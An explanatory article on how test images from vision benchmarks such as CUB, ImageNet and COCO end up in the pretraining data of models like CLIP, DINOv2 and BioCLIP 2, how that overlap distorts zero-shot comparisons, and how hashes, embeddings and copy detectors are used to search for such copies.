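# Overlap between pretraining data and test data in foundation models, and what it does to zero-shot comparisons

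## What a zero-shot score claims, and how pretraining data can undermine it

A foundation model is a model that its developers train once on a very large collection of data and then apply to many different tasks. Researchers often test such a model zero-shot, which means they set it a task, such as naming the bird in a photograph, without first giving it training examples for that task. The percentage of answers it gets right is its zero-shot accuracy. People tend to take a high score as a sign that the model can cope with new material, which follows only if neither the test material nor anything very like it was in the pretraining data. Pretraining data here means all the data the model learned from before the test, including the data used to produce any earlier weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from which its developers started.

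Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB) is a standard benchmark of 11,788 photographs covering 200 bird species. Wah, Branson and colleagues collected the photographs by searching Flickr and had crowd workers filter the results (*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, 2011). George Washington University's *Locating Images* describes a lab's search for those photographs in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. The lab selected entries whose captions contained one of the 200 species names, then compared their images with CUB's by perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that changes little when someone crops or brightens an image. The search found candidate copies and near copies, though some pairs with similar fingerprints looked different.

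Suppose one of those pairs is genuine, and the same photograph of an indigo bunting is in both the CUB test set and the web collection, where it has the words "indigo bunting" attached. A model trained on that collection has already seen the test photograph with its correct label. Caltech, which hosts CUB, warns on the dataset's page that a network pretrained on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), or on any pictures from Flickr, may have trained on part of the CUB test set.

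Benchmark builders have long divided their data into splits to avoid testing a model on its own training material, but this safeguard fails for models pretrained on web data. Developers fit the model on the training split, use a validation split to choose settings such as the length of training, and keep the test split aside for scoring. CUB has 5,994 training images and 5,794 test images, according to *Birds look like cars* (2025), and developers who want a validation split take it from the training images. This keeps the test images away from anyone who trains on CUB, but it doesn't keep copies of the same photographs elsewhere on the web out of pretraining data.

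### How a CLIP-style model names a bird

OpenAI's CLIP made zero-shot testing routine for images. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers. At each training step, Radford and colleagues took a batch of 32,768 pairs and adjusted both encoders to raise the similarity between the embeddings of each true pair and lower it for every mismatched pair.

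Classifying a CUB photograph then takes no further training:

1. The tester writes one sentence per class. A template from CLIP's official code, which George Washington University used for its bird tests, reads "a photo of a {class_name}, a type of bird".
2. The text encoder turns the 200 sentences into 200 embeddings. The tester computes these once and reuses them for every photograph.
3. The image encoder turns the photograph into one embedding.
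4. The tester computes the cosine similarity between the image embedding and each sentence embedding, and takes the class with the highest value as the answer.

In the notation of *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), slightly simplified, the predicted class for an image $x$ is

$$\hat{y} = \underset{y_i}{\operatorname{arg\,max}} \; \frac{f_{\text{img}}(x)\cdot f_{\text{text}}(p(y_i))}{\|f_{\text{img}}(x)\|\;\|f_{\text{text}}(p(y_i))\|}$$

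where $f_{\text{img}}$ and $f_{\text{text}}$ are the two encoders, $y_i$ is the name of the $i$-th class and $p(y_i)$ is the sentence built around it. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

To get probabilities, the tester divides each similarity by a small constant, the temperature, and applies a softmax, which exponentiates the results and rescales them to add up to 1. For example, with invented similarities of 0.31 for indigo bunting, 0.29 for blue grosbeak and 0.22 for brown pelican, and a temperature of 0.01, the probabilities are about 88%, 12% and nearly 0%. This conversion doesn't change the ranking.

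The sentence matters because a class name alone can be ambiguous. ImageNet, for example, has separate classes for the bird and the construction machine called "crane".

Radford and colleagues point out that each pretraining step is itself a small classification test, with 32,768 classes described in words and one example of each. If a test photograph is in the pretraining data with its species name in the caption, the model is therefore trained on nearly the same question it will later be tested on, with the right answer supplied. CLIP's training made 32 passes over the data, which gave the model repeated opportunities to learn such answers, but whether it retained any of them has to be measured.

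### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

Before CLIP, zero-shot learning meant recognising classes for which the model had no training images. *Zero-Shot Learning* (Xian, Lampert and colleagues, 2017) states that training and test classes must be disjoint. CUB, for example, is split by species. Developers train on 150 species, holding back 50 of those for validation, and test on the remaining 50. The model recognises the unfamiliar species from descriptions, such as CUB's 312 attributes, which include belly colour. On Xian and colleagues' strict reading, tuning settings on the test classes breaks the rule. Starting from a network pretrained on images of those classes also breaks it, because pretraining is part of training. They noticed that several of the field's standard splits shared test classes with ImageNet.

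Radford and colleagues deliberately widened the term "zero-shot" from generalisation to unseen categories to generalisation to unseen datasets. Under their usage, CLIP's score on CUB can count as zero-shot even if its pretraining data included any number of indigo bunting photos, as long as it wasn't trained on CUB's own training split. The newer test is useful because it measures whether a model works out of the box, which is what matters to someone who wants to sort bird photographs without labelling any.

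In *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning*, Pham, Dai and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that the test they use for their CLIP-style model, BASIC, differs from the older zero-shot test. Their example is a dog picture that a user uploaded as my_golden_retriever.jpg. A model that learns to connect the picture with those words, and uses that connection at test time, is not zero-shot in the older sense. They keep the name "zero-shot transfer" for the newer test, which allows relevant supervision during pretraining but none afterwards.

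A model can satisfy either rule and break the other:

| Model and test | No training images of the tested classes | No use of the benchmark's training split |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch on 150 CUB species, tested on the other 50 | Yes | No |
| CLIP, tested on all 200 CUB species | Almost certainly not | Yes |
| Trained on birds outside CUB's 200 species, tested on CUB as it stands | Yes | Yes |
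| Trained on CUB's training images, tested on its test images | No | No |

It is hard to find a real model for the third row. Pham, Chen and colleagues (2024) come close in *PEEB*, where they removed every CUB species from their own bird pretraining data for their stricter tests. But PEEB, their classifier, builds on CLIP's encoders, and OpenAI had not removed those species from CLIP's training data. Under the strict reading of Xian and colleagues, CLIP's pretraining counts too.

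The same difficulty affects work that keeps the older definition. *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2025), a review, trains models on 156 classes of the COCO-Stuff dataset and tests them on 15 others, which it calls unseen. Some of these models start from CLIP, whose web pretraining data very probably included the 15 classes, so they may meet neither definition of zero-shot despite being labeled that way.

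PEEB places CLIP in a third category, generalized zero-shot learning, in which the test mixes classes the model trained on with classes it did not. CLIP fits this category only loosely, because Xian and colleagues score the two groups of classes separately, which requires knowing which classes belong to which group. Nobody outside OpenAI can determine this for CLIP, since the company has not released the model's pretraining collection.

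Papers still use "zero-shot" in different ways. *Interpretable Zero-Shot Learning with Locally-Aligned Vision-Language Model* (2025) reports the accuracy of CLIP models on CUB and ImageNet as "ZSL performance", using the older field's abbreviation for zero-shot learning. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) doubts whether such tests should still count as zero-shot. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Remains OOD?* that large-scale pretraining has blurred the line between known and unknown concepts. A zero-shot figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper reporting it states what was unseen: the images, the classes or the dataset.

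The newer rule is also incomplete, because it forbids training on the benchmark's training split but doesn't cover copies of the test split on the web. A model can therefore comply even if its pretraining data included the test photographs. Information about the benchmark can also reach a model through its developers. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that while developing CLIP they repeatedly checked it against full validation sets containing thousands of labelled examples, which would not be available in a true zero-shot setting.

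### The kinds of overlap

Overlap is any test material, or material closely related to it, in the pretraining data. Leakage is the narrower case in which overlap gives the model information it is supposed to lack for the test. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) classifies leaked images by modality, coverage and degree.

Modality concerns what accompanied the image. If the bunting photograph entered the collection under an automatic file name such as 20160716_113957.JPG, only the image leaked. If it came with its test label, Ramos and colleagues call the leakage full. A web caption such as "Indigo bunting at our feeder" falls between these cases because it is not a CUB label but still names the species the model must identify.

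Which model benefits from duplicate photographs depends on where the copies are. Leakage within a dataset occurs when, for example, a photographer takes two shots of one bird on one branch, and the dataset's builders put one in the training split and the other in the test split. This favours a specialist, a model trained for that dataset, and usually doesn't help a CLIP-style model that never trained on the split. Leakage between datasets occurs when the test photograph also appears in a separate collection such as LAION-400M, and it favours the model with broad pretraining.

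Degree describes how alike the pictures are. An exact copy, which Ramos and colleagues call hard leakage, is the same image file or picture. A near copy, which they call soft leakage, is the same picture or scene with small changes, such as a tighter crop or the next frame from the same burst. Each case of overlap can be described by all three properties. For example, a cropped version of the bunting photograph in LAION-400M with an uninformative caption is an image-only near copy between datasets.

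Two looser kinds of overlap fall outside this scheme. One is class overlap, where the pretraining data contains the same classes as the test set but not the same images, such as photographs of other indigo buntings. *Birds look like cars* lists junco, hummingbird, pelican and albatross among the ImageNet classes that overlap with CUB, and *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) includes a similar caution about its own use of ImageNet weights on CUB. The match can be partial, since ImageNet labels a bird only as "albatross" while CUB gives the species.

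The other related kind of overlap is in style or source. The collection may contain no indigo buntings but thousands of other Flickr bird pictures, each with one sharp bird against a blurred background. CLIP's collection includes a filtered part of YFCC100M, a set of 100 million photographs. Radford and colleagues suspect it is rich in birds and flowers, because photographers like them.

How much overlap matters depends on what the score is used to claim. Class overlap invalidates a zero-shot claim in the older sense but is allowed in the newer one. A copy of a test image in the pretraining data invalidates both kinds of claim. Shared style is allowed under both, but it weakens the claim that a model can handle unfamiliar kinds of images, which is roughly how Radford and colleagues suggest interpreting zero-shot results on many standard datasets.

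### Why a web-scale model cannot be presumed clean

Benchmark builders and model developers have drawn on the same pool of pictures, sometimes with the same search terms. Radford and colleagues built CLIP's collection by searching for image-text pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 queries, and took up to 20,000 pairs per query. The queries included the names of Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume. Wah and colleagues note that every CUB species has a Wikipedia article, so many of the 200 species names were probably queries. Class overlap would then be largely a result of how the collection was built. It is less certain that the collection contains copies of the test images, but searches of public collections have found benchmark images. Radford and colleagues describe the worst case as a complete copy of a test dataset in the pretraining data. They add that developers can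 rule this out beforehand only if they know every test that anyone will later run.

The problem also doesn't affect all models equally. *ITO* (2026) follows typical current practice by scoring CLIP-style models on 26 public benchmarks after pretraining on collections that range from a few million pairs to about a billion (DataComp-1B). When it compares its method with CLIP on the same collection, any test images in that collection were available to both models, so the comparison is fair in that respect, though one model may still retain more than the other. Comparisons between models trained on different collections lack this protection, as Ramos and colleagues stress.

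Suppose two models would each correctly identify the birds in 600 of 1,000 test photographs if they had seen none of the photographs in pretraining. However, the first model's pretraining data includes 50 of them, and that model gets all 50 right instead of 30. It scores 62% and the second model scores 60%, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the first model is better at identifying birds.

Two models trained on a collection of the same name may have seen different data. Web collections often circulate as lists of links, some of which stop working over time. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) used an archived copy of CC3M, a set of web images captioned with the alternative text in a page's HTML. The copy held 2.9 million of the original 3.3 million pairs. A laboratory that downloaded CC3M in another year may have trained on a different subset, with different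 test images in it.

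## Tracing how test material enters a pretraining collection

A search for test photographs can miss some if the list of what the model learned from is incomplete. A lineage record provides this list, covering the data the model trained on, the weights it started from, any older data its developers mixed back in during training (called replay), and the other models that wrote its captions or filtered its images. For each entry, the compiler notes where the images came from, which benchmarks use the same source, what the developers removed, and what remains unknown.

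The data that developers announce can be a small part of what a model was trained on. *BIOCLIP* (Stevens, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a species-recognition model trained on TreeOfLife-10M, a collection of 10.4 million labelled images. About 6.6 million came from the Encyclopedia of Life (EOL), an online catalogue of species, 2.7 million from the training split of a benchmark called iNat21, and 1.1 million from BIOSCAN-1M, a set of laboratory photographs of insects. Training started from the weights of OpenAI's CLIP, so a record of the model's training data must also include CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs. TreeOfLife-10M makes up about 2.5% of the combined total.

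### Shared sources and stray copies

Two datasets can contain the same photograph because they drew on the same source, even if neither team copied from the other. That source is usually Flickr for general image benchmarks and often iNaturalist for species recognition. Volunteers post photographs of organisms on iNaturalist and identify them. The Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), which aggregates biological records, and the Encyclopedia of Life both take in these images. Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) note in *BIOCLIP 2* that benchmarks such as iNat21 and NeWT, a set of 164 yes-or-no tasks about wildlife photographs, use images from the same sources. Training data drawn from GBIF may therefore include test photographs from these benchmarks, even if the model's developers never downloaded either one.

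Gu and colleagues found that the test images' records were too tangled to identify and delete copies by matching photograph identifiers. A shared source therefore shows only that copies are possible, and finding them still requires comparing the images.

Copies elsewhere on the web are harder to trace, because photographers repost their pictures and other people copy them. Birds 525, one of the tests that Stevens and colleagues used, consists of pictures that its maker scraped from web searches, and no list of sources can show which of them are also in CLIP's collection. For any web-trained model, the entry for overlap should be "possible" until someone searches the training collection for the test pictures.

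### Benchmark images placed directly in a collection

Developers often add a benchmark's training split to a pretraining collection, as Stevens and colleagues did with iNat21. This is legitimate, but the model's score on that benchmark is no longer zero-shot, even in CLIP's looser sense.

Adding an existing dataset to a pretraining collection can bring in test images from a different benchmark, because many datasets reuse each other's pictures. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) dealt with this in *Grounded Language-Image Pre-training* when they trained GLIP, a model that draws boxes around objects named in a text. They wanted to test it on COCO, a standard benchmark for this task, so they removed COCO's images from a training set called GoldG. A larger version, GoldG+, contained part of COCO's 2017 validation set. For the model trained on GoldG+, they reported only the score on a separate COCO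 test set.

COCO's classes remained in GLIP's pretraining data after the images were removed, because GLIP also trained on Objects365, whose categories include all 80 of COCO's. Li and colleagues took an existing detector trained on Objects365, restricted its output to those 80 categories and tested it on COCO. It scored 43.6 on average precision, a 0–100 measure of detection quality, while an older detector trained on COCO itself scored 40.2. They give the similarity of the two datasets as one reason for GLIP's own zero-shot results. GLIP's lineage record should therefore list the images as removed and the classes as present.

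### Collections built around benchmark images

Some developers use benchmarks as search queries when collecting pretraining data. The best-documented case is DINOv2, Meta's image model, which learns from images without captions or labels. It has no text encoder, so testers usually train a simple classifier on its embeddings. Overlap can still raise the resulting scores, even though they aren't zero-shot.

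Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, built its collection, LVD-142M, in these steps:

1. They gathered more than a billion images from crawled web pages and removed duplicates, which left 1.1 billion.
2. They discarded images that closely resembled those in their evaluation datasets, which left 744 million.
3. They computed an embedding for every remaining image and for every image in a list of "seed" datasets, most of them benchmark training splits.
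4. For each image in a large seed dataset, they took the most similar web images: 4 per image for ImageNet-22k and 32 per image for ImageNet-1k, the smaller version on which most papers report scores.
5. For small seed datasets, they sorted the web images into 100,000 clusters and took 10,000 images from every cluster that matched more than three seed images, up to a limit of a million per seed dataset.

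CUB, with 5,994 training photographs, was one of the small seed datasets. Oquab and colleagues used those photographs to retrieve 1.3 million web images and kept a million, or about 167 for each CUB photograph. ImageNet's own pictures and the web images retrieved with them make up a much larger share, about 79% of LVD-142M.

In step 2, Oquab and colleagues discarded any image with a similarity above 0.45, a broader criterion than the 0.6 they used to find ordinary duplicates. This removed about a third of the pool, probably including many images that weren't copies. They describe the check only for the web pool, but they also added all 14.2 million images of ImageNet-22k directly. Caltech's warning that ImageNet may contain CUB test photographs applies to this part of the collection. So for CUB, the retrieved images are probably free of test copies, and ImageNet-22k is the part to search.

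A few seeds were not training splits. AmsterTime tests whether a model can match old photographs of Amsterdam to modern street views. The seed list includes 1,231 images of each kind, which are apparently the benchmark itself. Step 2 should have kept copies of them out of the retrieved images, but the model still trained on up to 1.8 million pictures chosen because they resembled the test images.

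A paper's data appendix is a better guide to how test material enters a pretraining collection than its general remarks. In their review of related work, Oquab and colleagues write that they filter images without pretrained encoders, but their data section describes retrieval with a network pretrained on ImageNet-22k.

A seed list can also support a guess about what a model has not seen. *Evaluating General Purpose Vision Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) argues that DINOv2 probably saw few or no medical images, and none from the radiology benchmarks in the study, because the seeds were everyday photographs. This is reasonable, but it should be recorded as an inference because nobody searched the collection.

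*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), the successor to DINOv2, started from about 17 billion images in public Instagram posts. It combined 1.7 billion images sampled evenly across clusters, a second set retrieved using seed datasets, and a third made up of public datasets, including ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-22k. One training step in ten used ImageNet-1k alone. With a million steps of 4,096 images each, that is about 320 passes over ImageNet-1k, if those steps used its 1.28 million training images.

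They also ran shorter training runs to compare the methods of choosing data. The figures are accuracies in percent, and all the ImageNet, iNaturalist and ObjectNet scores here come from labelled tests of the finished embeddings:

| Pretraining data | ImageNet-1k | iNaturalist 2021 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered pool | 84.8 | 70.1 | 70.3 |
| Even sampling across clusters | 85.4 | 81.3 | 72.3 |
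| Retrieval with seed datasets | 86.7 | 86.0 | 70.7 |
| Full mixture | 87.2 | 87.0 | 72.8 |

Retrieval raised the iNaturalist score by 15.9 points and barely changed the score on ObjectNet, a set of deliberately difficult pictures. It would be easy to read this as benchmark exposure. But even sampling, which used no benchmark as a query, produced 11.2 of those points, so most of the gain seems to come from better coverage of plants and animals. (Even sampling was not wholly independent of benchmarks, since Siméoni and colleagues formed the clusters with DINOv2's embeddings.)

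A comparison with a model trained on ordinary web data points the same way. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) observes that DINOv2's sources closely match common evaluation tasks, and instead draws its images from 15 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Siméoni and colleagues found that the resulting model, Web-DINO, scored 78.9% on the bird benchmark CUB, against DINOv2's 91.6%. But it slightly beat DINOv2 on cars, aircraft and food, although Oquab and colleagues had used those three benchmarks as seeds in the same way as CUB. Seeding alone therefore doesn't explain the gap on birds. ImageNet's many animal pictures are a more likely cause, which would also fit Web-DINO's lower score on cat and dog breeds. However, the two models also differ in size.

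Benchmarks can also guide the filtering of captioned images. *DataComp* (2023) filters a pool of image-text pairs in different ways and compares the resulting models on 38 datasets. Several of its filters keep images or captions that fall into clusters matched to ImageNet, which is also one of the test datasets. These filters favour pictures that resemble ImageNet's, so overlap in style and class is likely. A separate removal step determines whether copies of test images remain, so the record needs separate entries for the filter and the removal.

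### Exposure through other models

A model that writes captions or labels can pass on what it learned from a benchmark. *FFF* (Bulat, Ouali and Tzimiropoulos, 2024) used a captioning model, BLIP-2, to write five new captions for each training image. BLIP-2 had trained on about 100,000 images from COCO's training split, and COCO was one of the paper's tests. This can leak how COCO's annotators describe pictures, but not the test images themselves.

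Bulat and colleagues judged the effect to be minimal, if any, because COCO made up a small share of the 120 million images used to train BLIP-2. That reasoning is weak, since a few carefully written captions may shape a captioner's style more than their number suggests. Their results allow a rough check, because BLIP-2 had not trained on Flickr30k, another of their tests. At finding the right caption for a photograph, their model beat UniCLIP, an earlier model without synthetic captions, by 29.7 points on COCO and 33.0 on Flickr30k. If exposure to COCO were the main cause, the gain should be larger on COCO. The check is imperfect because the two benchmarks have similar captions, so a COCO-trained captioner could help with both.

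In GLIP, data enters by the same route, through labels. Li and colleagues trained a first model on human-annotated data and used it to draw boxes on 24 million captioned web images. This produced 78.1 million high-confidence labels, which they used to train the final model. The first model's training data therefore belongs in the final model's record. The same holds for distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. Oquab and colleagues made their smaller DINOv2 models this way, so those models are indirectly exposed to the data the large one was trained on.

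A model that only filters images passes on less information from its own training data than one that writes captions or labels, but it can still bias which images are kept. Some of DataComp's filters keep the 30% of image-text pairs with the highest CLIP similarity, and CLIP may score a pair highly because it trained on that pair.

### The record for BioCLIP 2

BioCLIP 2 is a good model to practise on because Gu and colleagues documented it unusually well. They trained it on TreeOfLife-200M, which holds nearly 214 million images labelled with species names or broader classifications. The images came from GBIF, EOL, BIOSCAN-5M (a larger successor to BIOSCAN-1M) and FathomNet, a database of ocean animals.

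| Entry | What the developers report | Tests that share a source | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBIF | 151 million citizen-science, 51.8 million museum and 0.6 million camera-trap images | NeWT; possibly Herbarium 19, PlantNet, Fungi and the camera-trap tests | Whether museum images include test specimens |
| EOL | Images from iNaturalist, Flickr, museums and others | Rare Species, NeWT | Near copies among images not from Flickr |
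| BIOSCAN-5M and FathomNet | Expert-annotated insects and ocean animals | None reported | Whether the insect or plankton tests share images |
| Starting weights | A CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, about two billion web pairs | Possibly any test with pictures on the web | No check against the tests described |
| Replay | 26 million random pairs from LAION-2B | As for the starting weights | No check against the tests described |
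| Filtering models | CLIP, BioCLIP, an animal detector and a face detector | BioCLIP trained on iNat21's training split | Effect on the selection, probably small |
| Caption models | None; labels are standardised biological names | None | Nothing |

iNaturalist is the most obvious route. It supplied 134.9 million of the GBIF images, about 63% of the whole collection, so copies of NeWT's test pictures were very likely in the original download. Gu and colleagues removed test images by comparing hashes, but they applied perceptual hashing, which can reveal near copies, only to GBIF's citizen-science images and EOL's images from Flickr. They considered it unreliable for museum specimens.

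That makes Herbarium 19 the test to check first. The task is to sort images of pressed plants into known and new species, and pressed plants are common in museum collections. BioCLIP 2 scored 48.6%, up from BioCLIP's 26.8%. On the paper's four other tests beyond ordinary species naming, the gains over BioCLIP ranged from 0.9 to 9.7 points. Training on 51.8 million museum images could produce this larger gain even if none of the test specimens were among them, so the result isn't evidence of leakage, though the documents don't rule it out.

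The LAION-2B entries are unresolved for every test, but they matter more for some comparisons than for others. Gu and colleagues compare BioCLIP 2 with the CLIP model whose weights it started from. BioCLIP 2 averages 55.6% zero-shot accuracy on species, and the CLIP model averages 25.5%. Both learned from LAION-2B, so test copies learned through the starting weights can't easily explain the difference. BioCLIP 2's training also replayed a sample of LAION-2B, which could have reinforced what the model had learned from some test copies. The sample was a little over 1% of LAION-2B, so most copies would have been left out, but any that were included were repeated because training made 30 passes over the data. The comparison with SigLIP is less reliable because SigLIP learned from a different web collection.

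LAION-2B is public, so an outsider can search what remains of it for the test images. The first BioCLIP started from OpenAI's weights, and the same search won't be possible for it unless OpenAI releases the data used to train them.

### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Gu and colleagues released the data and processing code for BioCLIP 2 along with the model, and few recent image models are documented as fully. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* names the archive it drew on and the period of the snapshots, January 2021 to January 2023, so anyone tracing test material knows where to look.

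Siméoni and colleagues give the size and origin of DINOv3's image pool, the number of clusters and the share of ImageNet batches. But their description of the data preparation doesn't name the seed datasets used for retrieval, and it introduces the public datasets with the word "including", so the list may be incomplete. It also doesn't mention discarding look-alikes of test images, a step that Oquab and colleagues took. The record should therefore list the removal of test images as unknown rather than absent.

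*Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) follows DINOv2's seeding procedure, using DINOv2 to search a pool of about two billion web images for ones similar to its seed images. The seeds come from ImageNet-1k, ImageNet-21k, two large collections of landmark and street photographs, and twenty more datasets "chosen to cover a wide range of downstream tasks". These twenty include the standard benchmarks ADE20K, Cityscapes and NYU-Depth v2, so the collection contains images selected for their likeness to those benchmarks. Because the pool is in-house, outsiders can only examine the finished model to find out whether the pool also held the test images.

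## Searching a known pretraining collection for test images

Anyone with enough storage can search a public collection such as LAION-2B for test images, in five steps:

1. Compute a fingerprint, either a hash or an embedding, for every test image.
2. Compute the same fingerprint for every image in the collection, and find the closest few for each test image.
3. Choose a threshold beyond which a pair counts as a candidate copy.
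4. Look at the candidate pairs, or a random sample of them, and decide which are copies.
5. Report the share of test images with a confirmed copy, and estimate how many candidates were false and how many copies the search missed.

Step 4 is slow, and many searches leave it out.

### File hashes and perceptual hashes

The fastest fingerprint to compute is a file hash such as MD5, which reduces a file of any size to 128 bits. Identical files always have the same hash, and different files almost never share one by accident. But changing a single pixel produces an entirely different hash, so MD5 misses any copy that a website has resized or recompressed.

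Hashing the decoded pixels is slightly less strict than hashing the file, because it ignores changes to the file's format or metadata. *Visual Parallel Search* (2026) counts identical files, identical pixels and look-alikes separately. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) hashes a scan's pixels but not its patient identifier or label, so the hash would match copies of one scan filed under two patients.

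Gu and colleagues combined MD5 with a perceptual hash, PDQ, to keep test images out of BioCLIP 2's training data. They recorded two MD5 hashes per image, one for the original download and one for their resized version, whose longer side was at most 720 pixels. The MD5 hashes were enough to exclude the Rare Species images, which came from the Encyclopedia of Life. They used PDQ for test images that might have entered the training data some other way.

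PDQ and the older pHash start by shrinking the image to a small greyscale grid. A discrete cosine transform then describes the grid as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. The hash keeps only the coarse patterns and stores one bit for each, depending on whether its strength is above or below the median. pHash usually has 64 bits and PDQ has 256. The distance between two images is the number of bits that differ, which is about half for unrelated images. Gu and colleagues used a strict limit, removing training images at a PDQ distance below 10 from a test image.

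Perceptual hashes depend on an image's coarse layout, so they miss copies whose layout has been changed. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large text-to-image dataset, lists horizontal flips, large crops, colour shifts, watermarks and replaced backgrounds among the edits that cause this. A tight crop around the bird is a natural edit for a wildlife photograph, and it could hide a copy of a CUB image.

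Different images with the same layout can cause the opposite error, a false match. *Towards On-Policy Data Evolution for Visual-Native Multimodal Deep Search Agents* (2026) reports a pHash comparison between a model's training data and 2,371 benchmark images. It produced 51 candidates, and manual review rejected all of them. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) avoids perceptual hashing as its main check on chest radiographs because they all share one layout, so the hashes of many distinct images collide.

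This is also why Gu and colleagues didn't use PDQ on museum specimens. They checked the 52 million museum and camera-trap images from GBIF, about a quarter of the collection, with MD5 alone, so a resized copy of a herbarium sheet from the test set could have gone undetected.

The choice of hash matters less when copies are plentiful. In *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (2023), one perceptual hash matched 93.3% of a benchmark's test images to its training split, and a simpler one that compares each pixel with the average brightness matched 93.5%. The similar rates are reassuring, but both hashes rely on coarse layout and could make some of the same mistakes.

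### Embeddings and nearest-neighbour search

Embeddings from a model such as CLIP can match an image to its edited copy after many edits that prevent a hash match, because the model has learned to place pictures with similar content close together. This also makes copies harder to distinguish from different photographs of the same subject, since two separate photographs of indigo buntings have similar embeddings.

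The searcher computes the cosine similarity between each test image's embedding and those of the images in the collection, and keeps the nearest neighbours. Checking CUB's 5,794 test images against all 407 million in LAION-400M would take about 2.4 trillion comparisons. Searchers therefore often build an index that groups similar embeddings, and search only the groups most likely to contain a match. This is much faster but can miss the true nearest neighbour.

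Ramos and colleagues ran into two problems when searching LAION-400M for test images. A single index over the whole collection retrieved poorly, so they built a separate one for each block of a million images. They also found that LAION's published CLIP embeddings didn't quite match those from OpenAI's own code, and had to rescale their test images to compensate. Either problem could have lowered the measured overlap without producing an error message. A simple safeguard is to search first for images already known to be in the collection.

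To choose an encoder, Ramos and colleagues altered 5,000 photographs from Flickr30k and tried to find the originals among all 31,783 in the dataset. CLIP, DINOv2 and an ImageNet-trained ResNet-152 found every unaltered photograph. DINOv2 handled colour changes best but was weaker on crops, flips and rotations, which they consider the most common changes in copies across datasets. They chose CLIP, partly because LAION already supplied CLIP embeddings.

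*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) showed that camera and processing settings can also be recovered from an image's embedding. In one comparison, an image's similarity to a query depended on whether the two had the same JPEG quality, as well as on their content. Two different frames from the same model of camera trap may therefore have more similar embeddings than their content warrants, and a recompressed copy may have an embedding less similar to the original's than it should be.

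### Trained copy detectors

A copy detector is an encoder trained to tell copies from look-alikes. Its developers crop, filter and overlay each training image in many ways, then train the network to place all versions of one image together and every other image further away, even if it shows the same subject. *Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge* (2022), a report on a contest for such detectors, credits this approach and the use of strong, unusual edits that imitate real copying. Score normalisation, which adjusts for images that resemble almost everything, also helped.

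SSCD, introduced in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (2022), is a common choice for finding copied images. *MONET* applies it with a similarity threshold of 0.75, at which 90% of the pairs flagged in the contest's data were copies. *MONET* also inspected random pairs from successive bands of similarity, each 0.05 wide. SSCD still made mistakes on pictures built from a template, scoring some pairs above 0.9 although their data and titles were completely different.

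For a large collection, a fast detector can shortlist candidates for a slower one that compares pairs of images in detail. *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection* (2026) reports that the first stage narrowed a million reference images to 400 per query and kept 94.3% of the true copies. The second stage narrowed the 400 to 10, which still included 93.4% of all true copies. Most of the loss came in the first stage, and later stages cannot recover copies it missed.

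Software can also check a candidate pair geometrically, by finding distinctive points in both images and testing whether a single change of position, scale and perspective maps one set onto the other. In *CropCop* (2026), a study of plant-disease images, this check confirmed 1,932 candidate pairs and rejected 99. An earlier version of the check had used a faulty score, and *CropCop* reopened the decisions that depended on it.

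### How much of the standard benchmarks is in LAION-400M

Ramos and colleagues carried out the broadest of these searches, covering 20 splits of seven datasets: ImageNet, COCO, Flickr30k, OpenImages, TextCaps, CC3M and LAION-400M. They counted a pair as an exact copy if its CLIP similarity was at least 0.98, and as a near copy if it was between 0.95 and 0.98. Adding the two gives these totals for LAION-400M:

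| Benchmark | Images searched for (approx.) | Share matched in LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|
| OpenImages | 166,000 | 10.67% |
| TextCaps | 3,400 | 9.60% |
| ImageNet | 150,000 | 4.64% |
| COCO | 80,000 | 4.59% |
| Flickr30k | 32,000 | 1.81% |

The first two rows aren't independent, because TextCaps is a captioned subset of OpenImages. Near copies made up most of the overlap. In ImageNet's validation set, the search found 271 exact copies and 2,281 near copies, so a search for exact copies alone would have missed about nine in ten of these matches. OpenCLIP, a model trained on LAION, also scored higher on the matched images.

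Smaller collections also contained test images. About 1.5% of COCO's test and validation images had an exact copy in OpenImages' training split, and ImageNet's training split held exact copies of images from every benchmark searched. Some datasets had test images that matched their own training images, including around 3.5% of ImageNet's test images.

The true rates are probably higher than these. Ramos and colleagues chose strict thresholds to avoid false matches, and used their altered Flickr30k photographs to measure how many copies those thresholds missed. The 0.98 threshold caught every unaltered copy but only 8% of the altered ones, and 0.95 caught 16% of the altered ones. The LAION search therefore missed some altered copies too, but probably a smaller share, because the test alterations included 45-degree rotations and inverted colours, which are presumably rare on the web. Dividing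 the LAION rates by 0.16 would therefore probably overcorrect.

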